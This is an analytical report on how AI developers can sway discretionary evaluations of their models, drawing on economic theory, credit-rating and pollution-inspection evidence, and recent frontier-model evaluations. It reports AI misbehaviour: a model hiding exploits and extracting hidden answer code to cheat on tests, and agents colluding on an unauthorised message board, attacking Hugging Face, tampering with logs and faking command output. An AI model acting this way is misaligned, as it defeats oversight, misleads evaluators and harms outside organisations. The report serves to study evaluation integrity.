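# Pressure on AI evaluators and the gaming of discretionary evaluation

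## Who evaluates AI systems, and where judgement enters

An AI evaluation is a structured test or review of an AI system. Usually someone gives the system questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find security holes in software. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or exceeding instructions, and some examine the safety practices of the company that builds the system, called the developer. The evaluator is whoever does the test or review, and is often the developer itself.

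Rules settle only part of an AI evaluation. The evaluator still has to decide which danger to look for, how to score an odd answer and what to publish, and this freedom is called discretion. A developer games a discretionary evaluation when it tries to get a good verdict by influencing the evaluator or arranging the test so that the judgement favours it, rather than by building a better system. Bond issuers, polluting factories and drug companies also deal with evaluators who have discretion, and researchers have measured some of the consequences in those fields.

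### The evaluators

Developers' own staff do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess whether a model crosses a capability threshold linked to severe harm and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders come in to confirm that work, try different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer then reports the tests in a system card, a document it publishes with the model.

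Outside evaluators include nonprofits, companies, a government institute and leaderboard operators. Two of the nonprofits are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how well models work on their own over long tasks, and SecureBio, which tests their biological capabilities. The startup Gray Swan has a public tracker of model risks. The UK government has its AI Security Institute, and leaderboard operators rank many models on a common test. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. The same evaluator can have different relationships with different developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations and labels the 2025 tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement", but counts those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships.

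Writing a test and running it are also separate jobs, though *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the line between them is sometimes unclear. The test may be written by a government, a government contractor, a grant-funded group or the model's developer. A company can therefore run an outsider's test on its own model, with settings it chooses, and report the score.

The best count of evaluations done outside the developers comes from a 2026 mapping, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and roughly 165 came from outside. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and some receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate. The count covers only what developers chose to cite, so it reveals little about work done without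 them. Such work is substantial in one field, social impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

### What hangs on the verdict

A verdict can change whether and how a developer releases a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels of dangerous capability called High and Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, with matching safeguards, but treated none as High in AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI released at High for self-improvement, and its system card, as the blogger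 thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports the company's strongest safeguards yet. Safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so a developer has some interest in keeping its models below these thresholds.

Market pressure can push in the opposite direction. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, Gray Swan intends its tracker to give organisations a common reference for comparing models they may adopt. These buyers see large differences between models. On a test of how often models exploit gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Insurers, investors and public purchasers also want verdicts they can rely on, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An alarming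 result can also be good publicity. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening capability findings to their own advantage, partly through what they feature in system cards. Whether a developer wants a high or low score therefore depends on the test and on who reads the result.

Legal duties have also begun to apply to outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois bill, SB 315. The bill requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no law yet mandates third-party evaluation. The two statements are compatible only if "evaluation" means testing a model, because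 the Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance with the act.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The report is unusually open about the choices METR made during the evaluation.

The first choice was which risk to test for. METR tested what the model could do and gave less attention to whether the model could be trusted, because it considered capability still the main limit on a catastrophic loss of control. An evaluator who rejected that premise would have run other tests. The second choice was which version of the model to test. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual refusals, and access to the model's raw reasoning. If METR had received only the public product, it could have mistaken a refusal for an inability.

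The choice of which models to count matters just as much when estimating a trend. In November, METR estimated that improvement in Anthropic's models had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. An Anthropic system card had earlier put the factor at 1.7, but METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

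METR next chose the tasks and the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. It used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks, and the cheating rate it reports for Sol comes from its own ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR suspects that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Its results had already shifted with a change of setup in January, when METR (2026) adopted the 1.1 suite and new test software and re-estimated 14 models. Every figure changed somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

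The largest effect came from the scoring rule. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. In essence METR fits a falling curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, β is how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. Results on the long tasks determine where the curve drops. If a model fails most of them, h is within the range of task lengths in the suite. If it passes nearly all of them, the curve has hardly begun to fall by the longest task, and h has to be extrapolated.

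Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on that harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

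| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | none stated |

There is a case for each row. Counting a stolen answer as a failure is reasonable because the model did not do the task, but it understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task was never meant to measure. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which made the interval very wide.

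The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 24. The usual error bars would not have shown this, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only chance variation once the rule is chosen, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. Sol's rank also changes with the estimate. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR could have followed its standard rule and reported only 11.3 hours. Instead, it used its discretion to publish all three values and described none of them as a robust measurement, which made the report more honest.

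METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because it distrusted its own numbers, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement, and part of the evidence came from the company under test.

Thresholds stated in words leave even more room for judgement. Anthropic's policy has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and no formula determines whether a twofold speed-up counts as dramatic. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra compared her colleagues'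 later findings with the policy in November and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The last choices are about what the published text says. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says there was an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone at their request. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording for Anthropic's system card.

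### Discretion and secrecy are different things

Whether an evaluation is rule-bound is a separate question from whether it is published, though discretion and secrecy are easily treated as one complaint, and rules and openness as one remedy. An evaluation is rule-bound to the extent that fixed criteria, set before anyone knows the result, determine how to test, score and pass a model. It is published to the extent that outsiders can read it. Some rule-bound evaluations are published and others are secret, and the same is true of discretionary ones.

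METR's routine time horizons are almost entirely rule-based. METR publishes its method, counts cheating as failure and posts the values on a web page, though somebody must still recognise the cheating. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes an evaluation that relied openly on judgement. Hong's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, gave six models real tasks from its own work and announced that none met its "employee standard". Readers know that the standard is Epoch AI's, though another employer might set a different one.

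The benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with METR are an example of rules applied in private. A benchmark normally scores answers by a fixed procedure, but METR relied on these scores in its verdict on Sol without publishing them. The decision whether to involve outside evaluators at all is an example of discretion exercised in private. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent tests of a model "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and an internal advisory group may request further assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% on replication by third parties, partly because so much depends on its leadership's discretion.

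A developer or evaluator can publish the criteria, the test items (the individual questions or tasks) and the results separately. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the rules, task and records are all public. With Sol, METR published its scoring rule and results, but parts of the tasks, such as the tests that checked the answers, were supposed to stay hidden from the model. A developer may also run a benchmark whose rules and questions are public without releasing its score. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that catalogues published scores, leaves such missing scores blank rather than estimating them.

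Developers often publish a score but omit the prompts, the model settings or the name of whoever ran the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting this context, including who the auditor was, what access it had and who reviewed the report. Reports can also state conclusions without the evidence for them. The main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to keep confidential information from rival developers.

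Some people who want less secrecy still want some things kept private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection as much as developers do. Secret test questions are an obvious case, because an evaluator who sends them to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer access to them.

Fixed scoring rules work better for checking whether a program runs than for judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. As models master the tasks that such rules can score, evaluators move towards the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows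 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, and an outsider who wants to check that finding has to know what they meant by useful.

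## Why room for judgement attracts lobbying

A developer that dislikes how an evaluator applies a word like "useful" can build a better model or try to change the evaluator's mind. Arguing achieves nothing when a fixed rule decides the verdict, but when the evaluator decides, a well-timed briefing or complaint may work, and it probably costs less than training a new model. In the 1980s, economists analysed the same behaviour among employees who want something from their managers, and their reasoning applies fairly well to AI evaluation.

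### Influence activities

*Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) considers employees who cannot easily change jobs. Their managers will later make decisions that help or hurt them, and their contracts usually do not compensate them for the harmful ones. If a manager has discretion over such a decision, the affected employees will waste time trying to sway it. Economists use the term "influence activity" for effort spent on changing a decision-maker's verdict instead of improving what is judged.

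Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, added that often the only people who have the facts a decision needs also have a stake in the outcome, and they can shape the evidence as they gather it and pass it on. An AI developer is in this position. It knows how it trained the model and what its own staff found, and its revenue may depend on the verdict.

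In a chapter for Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Milgrom and Roberts describe three ways that attempts to influence decisions harm an organisation. First, people spend time on persuasion that they could have spent on their work. A candidate for promotion, for example, polishes credentials and neglects current work. Second, managers make worse decisions because they have to rely on distorted information. Third, the organisation's defences do harm of their own, since a rule that stops lobbying will sometimes prevent a good decision too. Anyone who proposes to cure bias by removing discretion has to take this third harm into account.

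Influence costs differ from the costs of corruption. A manager with discretion may take bribes, favour relatives or intervene needlessly because it feels like part of the job. Honest, capable managers with the right incentives would avoid most of these problems. Milgrom and Roberts argue that influence costs would remain even then, because other people would still gain from trying to sway the manager's decisions. Likewise, a developer will still gain by choosing carefully what to show an AI evaluator, even if the evaluator has complete integrity.

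An evaluator cannot credibly promise to ignore attempts at influence. A firm that promises to promote its most productive worker has the same problem. When the time comes, it would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job, and workers who foresee this will work on their qualifications instead of their output. Similarly, if METR had vowed to disregard anything OpenAI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have used the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and its verdict would have been less informed. Developers can expect evaluators to listen when the information is useful, and can prepare what they share with that in mind.

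A resolution not to interfere can fail in a similar way. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Houston had paid key people large production bonuses, and a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply one standard of compensation to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that mistaken intervention from the top and envy from other divisions both played a part. They infer this from a single case, which illustrates the theory but does little to test it.

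An evaluator might instead listen and discount what it hears. This can work if the evaluator understands the speaker's incentives. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which depends on the military for information about military spending. Congress cannot tell how far officers are driven by rivalry between the services, personal ambition or real concern about national security. Even if it could, it would still have to guess what the officers knew. AI evaluators may face a worse problem. If they do not know whether a developer wants a high or a low score, they may correct in the wrong direction.

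### Limiting influence, and what it costs

Milgrom and Roberts describe three ways to discourage excessive influence. An organisation can limit access to its decision-makers, change its criteria so that they favour productive work, or pay people directly to spend their effort well. In their model, an efficient organisation always adjusts access and criteria first and uses financial incentives only as a last resort.

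An evaluator can limit access without refusing all contact. Around 1980, the diamond company De Beers assembled a box of stones for each of its regular buyers and named a price. Buyers could inspect the stones for as long as they liked but could not negotiate the price or the contents. If the sales staff agreed with a buyer's claim that a stone was in the wrong category, they adjusted the box. Milgrom and Roberts use the case to explain how a seller can save the cost of haggling, but an evaluator could similarly let developers correct errors without letting them bargain over conclusions. METR attempted something similar through an understanding with OpenAI, under which OpenAI's staff checked the Sol report only for confidential material. De Beers could enforce its rule because it supplied more than 80% of the world market and stopped inviting buyers who refused their boxes, whereas an evaluator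 who needs the developer's permission to see a model has no such power.

Milgrom advises limiting discretion most for decisions that matter a great deal to the people competing over them but little to the organisation as a whole. Ranking two nearly identical models on a leaderboard is probably such a decision, because it may move customers from one developer to the other while the public gains little from a subtle judgement about which is better. A decision about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, by contrast, affects everybody. If a rigid rule gets that decision wrong, the harm could far outweigh the benefit of less lobbying.

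Another approach keeps discretion but reduces what people can gain by influencing it. Milgrom and Roberts point to Japanese firms that consulted their employees widely but promoted largely by seniority, offered key staff lifetime employment and kept pay differences within an age group small. Their employees had little to gain from steering a decision, so managers could listen to them more safely. But promotion by seniority sometimes puts a less able person in charge. The equivalent for AI evaluation would be to make less depend on any single verdict, for instance by basing a decision on several evaluations.

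Milgrom and Roberts argue that any centralised authority, public or private, invites wasteful lobbying, whereas some economists had blamed the waste on government intervention alone. A government institute that tests AI models would therefore attract lobbying as a nonprofit does, although its duties and legal powers might make the lobbying less effective.

### Collusion between evaluator and developer

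In the theory of influence, the evaluator wants the right answer and the developer makes it harder to find. But the evaluator may also side with the developer. The standard model of this is Jean Tirole's, from 1986. It has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports on the agent to the principal. In AI evaluation, the principal would be the public or a regulator, the agent would be the developer, and the supervisor would be the evaluator. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) later extended Tirole's model.

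If the supervisor finds evidence that would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of that money to report finding nothing. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor for reporting the evidence by at least as much as the supervisor would receive from the agent for hiding it. The reward has to rise with the agent's stake, so the principal may find it cheaper to reduce the stake. A developer could also offer an evaluator something other than money, such as future work or early access to its next model, and neither of them would have to mention a bargain.

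Bac and Kucuksenel distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal not to look, in which the agent pays in advance and the supervisor stops monitoring. The distinction matters for AI because someone checking an evaluator's records might detect an altered score but would have little to check if nobody ran the test. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the principal can ignore deals not to look if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This is only partly reassuring for AI because, although some tests are cheap, evaluating long autonomous tasks or biological capabilities can require many hours of expert work.

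The risk of collusion is sometimes a reason to allow more discretion. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) concludes that giving middle managers in large organisations more discretion can raise productivity by preventing collusion between them and the workers below them. The result holds if collusion reduces the organisation's total surplus and the colluding parties have different information. It is hard to tell from outside whether an evaluator and a developer meet these conditions, so collusion theory alone cannot settle how much discretion an evaluator should have.

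### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content lawmakers supply before people act, and a standard as one whose content an adjudicator supplies afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Fixed criteria for an AI evaluation are rules, but Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research is closer to a standard, because someone settles its meaning only when a model may already have crossed it.

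Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a command is from when its content is decided. A one-line rule can settle a matter in advance, while a developer's safety policy may run to dozens of pages and still leave the decisive term to be interpreted later, so the length of a policy is a poor guide to how much discretion it leaves.

A rule is more worthwhile when many similar cases will come up. Someone has to work out its content in advance, including for situations that may never occur. With a standard, an adjudicator works out only the cases that arise, but has to start afresh each time, and in the meantime everyone else has to guess the result. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a command if they can easily find out how it applies to them. METR's time horizon suits a rule because METR estimates it for one model after another. When a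 danger appears in a single model, there is no time to write a good rule, and waiting for one would mean ignoring the danger.

Rules also cover some cases they should leave out and miss others they should cover. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for every model with a software time horizon above some number of hours. It would cover a harmless model that is very good at writing accounting software and miss a model with modest software skills that could give dangerous help in biology. A judge could treat the two differently, but then both developers would have a reason to argue that their model is the exception.

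Kaplow's comparison assumes that the authorities know what compliance costs. A developer normally knows this better than its evaluator, and under a standard it can gain by exaggerating the burden before the evaluator decides what is reasonable. A rule already in force removes that opportunity, although the developer may well have used the same argument while officials were drafting it. Milgrom and Roberts make the related point that courts and government agencies have less discretion than a firm's executives because they have to justify their actions by the rule they are enforcing.

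### A worked example

Fixed criteria do not remove the incentive to game an evaluation, because a developer that cannot sway the judge can still try to inflate its score, for instance by training its model on the test questions. A toy model, created for this report, illustrates how the incentives to sway the judge and to inflate the score interact.

Suppose a model's true quality is q. A verdict combines an evaluator's judgement, with weight d, and a fixed score, with weight 1−d. If the developer does nothing, both equal q. The developer can raise the judgement by e points through influence and the score by g points through inflation, so the verdict is:

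d(q + e) + (1−d)(q + g) = q + de + (1−d)g

Each point on the verdict is worth B to the developer. Influence costs it ce²/2 and inflation costs it ag²/2. Here c measures how hard the evaluator is to sway and a how hard the score is to inflate. Because of the squares, every further point costs more than the one before. The developer chooses e and g to maximise its gain:

B[de + (1−d)g] − ce²/2 − ag²/2

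It keeps adding influence until another small amount costs as much as it brings in. A small increase in e brings in dB and costs ce, so the developer stops at e = dB/c. The same reasoning for the score gives g = (1−d)B/a. Putting these into the verdict gives the total bias, the number of points by which the verdict exceeds q:

bias = B[d²/c + (1−d)²/a]

The weights appear squared because a larger weight on judgement makes influence more worthwhile, so the developer exerts more of it, and also gives each point of influence more effect on the verdict. Minimising the expression gives d = c/(a + c), and the bias is then B/(a + c).

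With B = 10 and c = 5, the table shows the bias for a score that is as easy to shift as the evaluator (a = 5) and for one that is four times as hard to shift (a = 20).

| Weight on judgement, d | Bias if a = 5 | Bias if a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score only) | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 (judgement only) | 2 | 2 |

When the score and the evaluator are equally easy to shift, using only judgement gives the same bias as using only the score. An even mixture halves that bias, because the developer makes half the effort on each and each effort has half the effect. A score that is harder to inflate deserves more weight, but the best weight on judgement is still 0.2, not zero. In this model, the developer's spending on gaming equals B/2 times the bias, so the weight that minimizes bias also minimizes that spending. Making less depend on the verdict reduces B, and halving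 B halves the bias at every weight.

The model assumes that nobody can correct the verdict afterwards, which favours fixed scores and underestimates the reader. A reader who knew B, a and c could calculate the bias and subtract it, leaving only the wasted effort. Real readers do not know these numbers, which may differ between developers. If judgement alone decides and one developer faces c = 5 while its equally good rival faces c = 10, the biases are 2 and 1, so the developer with the easier route to the evaluator comes out one point ahead.

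The more serious omission is information. The model treats the score as a perfect measure of quality until someone inflates it, so judgement contributes nothing except a second target that makes gaming less effective. In practice a good evaluator notices things that no test covers. To allow for this, let the score and the judgement each have a random error, independent of the other, with variance 1 for the score and 0.25 for the judgement. The expected squared error of the verdict is then:

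bias² + 0.25d² + (1−d)²

With a = 20, the expected squared error is smallest at d = 0.4, twice the weight that minimised bias. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the bias from 0.4 to 0.5 but reduces the expected squared error from 0.81 to 0.65. The numbers are invented, but in general, if judgement is more accurate than the score, giving it more weight can be worth some additional bias.

The model also leaves out that influence can improve a verdict. A developer who tells an evaluator that an AI system failed a task because the server crashed is trying to change the verdict, and is right to do so. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that influence activities may bring benefits as well as costs. An evaluator who cuts off all contact to avoid misleading arguments will also miss good ones.

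### Discretion in credit ratings

Testing whether evaluators use discretion in the direction the theory predicts requires a rule-based verdict and a discretionary verdict on the same thing, and later evidence of which was right. AI evaluation seldom provides all three, but the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) did.

A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche have first claim on the money, so a rating agency may give that tranche its best rating, AAA, even if many of the underlying debts are risky. Issuers generally want a large AAA tranche because investors accept a lower return on it. The agency's model calculated how large the AAA tranche could be, but analysts could depart from the result.

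Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a top rating agency's model results with the final outcomes for 916 CDOs. The agency frequently made favourable adjustments beyond its main model, which led to increasingly large AAA tranches. The factors that might have justified the adjustments did not explain them well, but CDOs for which the model allowed a smaller AAA tranche received larger adjustments.

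CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This is evidence against an innocent explanation of that pattern, in which the model was too strict with some CDOs and good analysts adjusted those upwards. Adjustments that corrected the model's mistakes should not have predicted worse performance.

A companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011), compares the assumptions of two departments at a single agency, the ratings division that rated new CDOs and the surveillance department that monitored them later. The two had different financial incentives, and the ratings division made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the underlying debts, long gaps between the reports and the 2007 collapse of the CDO market did not explain the difference. CDOs with more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded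 later. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, it appears that 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key rating criteria. Investors do not seem to have noticed the differences, since the CDOs' yields at sale did not reflect them.

These results are good evidence that discretion favoured the issuers, but weaker evidence of lobbying, because nobody recorded what issuers said to analysts. Issuers may have pressed for larger tranches, or the agency may have offered them unprompted to win business. The second would be misuse of discretion by the decision-maker, not influence in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. Telling the two apart requires changing the evaluator's own incentives, as in the experiment on auditors' pay described in a later section. The comparison also uses the agency's model as the benchmark, so if issuers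 chose their debts to suit that model, the ratings contained a further bias that the adjustments do not reveal.

### Discretion in pollution inspections

Evidence from India shows that an organisation can lose by taking discretion away. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran a field experiment with an environmental regulator, which their replication data identify as the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants. It had to assign the extra inspections at random, so officials could not direct them at the plants they suspected most.

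The experiment succeeded by the usual administrative measures. Duflo and colleagues reported that treatment plants were more than twice as likely as control plants to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, so a regulator judged by its number of visits would have looked twice as effective. But they found that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions at least around five times the limit, and that compliance rose only slightly.

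The probable reason is that the random visits went to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate in their 2014 working paper that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group. Serious costs fell mainly on extreme polluters, and officials were more likely to visit those plants when they used their own judgement.

To estimate how much that judgement helped, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator chose its targets and used the experiment to identify the main parameters. When the regulator chose freely, it concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half the plants received fewer than one. In simulations, the inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model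 as well as the experiment, so the threefold figure is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits. The regulator also had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Plants had strong reason to lobby against visits, and some may have succeeded. Officials' discretion was still valuable despite any such influence. The estimate already accounts for lobbying because it is based on the plants that officials actually chose to visit, under whatever pressure they faced.

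The credit analysts used discretion to change a model's result, while the pollution inspectors used it to choose which plants to visit, then compared what they found with an existing emission limit. An AI evaluator could work like the inspectors, with freedom to investigate whatever seems most dangerous but fixed rules for scoring the results. Some judgement about results would remain, because instruments can measure a plant's emissions but there is no agreed unit for deception. Outside evaluators also have less freedom than the inspectors to choose where to look, since they usually need the developer's consent to investigate a suspected problem in an unreleased AI model.

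## Control over access and publication

Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test its unreleased models, read its logs and question its staff. This reverses Milgrom and Roberts's remedy of limiting access to decision-makers, because the company under review decides what its reviewers can access. The company also usually sees their report before the public does.

### How a finding can change without an order

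The developer first decides what to give the evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. An evaluator may then, for example, mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it, even if nobody at the developer asked for a favourable result.

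The developer and the evaluator then agree on what to study. OpenAI describes its earlier work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. An evaluator can therefore be free to choose its methods and still never examine the area where the developer is weakest. Readers who overlook the agreed scope may assume that the evaluator examined that area and found no problems.

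The developer may also choose which employees the evaluator can interview. The people who built a safeguard know it best but have some reason to defend it, while its strongest critic may work on another team. Employees can also withhold information without being told to, particularly if they think a colleague lost a job for talking to outsiders.

The developer reads the evaluator's draft, and its comments can correct errors. It may also suggest that a heading is alarmist or that a caveat should come earlier. An evaluator who accepts each suggestion on its merits can end up with a much milder report, even if all the facts remain. Redaction is more direct, because the developer asks the evaluator to remove information. According to Reuters, which saw one such contract, developers' existing terms can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. METR worked under a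 similar rule when it assessed several developers together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

The developer's last decision is whether to invite the evaluator again, and the evaluator can anticipate this decision at every earlier step. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

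Even an evaluator that cares only about safety has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose it expects to evaluate a developer five more times and thinks a blunt paragraph has a one-in-ten chance of ending its access. By publishing the paragraph, it would lose half an evaluation on average (0.1 × 5). If the public would learn less from the paragraph than from half an evaluation, leaving it out is reasonable. But the same reasoning applies to the next report, so the public may get a series of softened reports even if the developer never makes a threat. Unlike a marked redaction, a paragraph that was never written gives readers no sign that something is missing.

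### The Hugging Face inquiry

Most of these pressures appear in the inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, were assessing how the models had behaved and would publish the terms and scope of their work.

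Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the investigation without payment from OpenAI, and its findings are unflattering to the developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also tried to tamper with logs, and in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent deliberately faked a command's output.

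However, the agreed scope was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had itself disclosed at a security conference that agents had been using such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July, but METR and Redwood could not check this account. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. Greenblatt adds that the researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

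The inquiry therefore covered what the agents did and left out most of what the company did. This is partly understandable, since three people could not have investigated everything in a few days, and OpenAI had hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what the agents had done inside the networks. But according to The Decoder, METR had called on AI companies to find out what "motives" drove serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, ideally with independent researchers in charge. The agreement did not cover how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour.

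Time was also a problem. OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but they ended up spending six days there over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had published after the first visit, they might have drawn confident conclusions from an incomplete record, without any sign that anyone meant to mislead them. OpenAI did respond to their complaint, but they depended on its willingness to do so.

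The researchers could not read everything in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as writing that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis used models similar to those in the incident and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. He called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A shortage of time can thus bias a finding in the developer's favour, although here the researchers noticed the bias and warned their readers.

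OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The report opens with a statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. The researchers also said they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR had said it made no changes to the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report at OpenAI's request.

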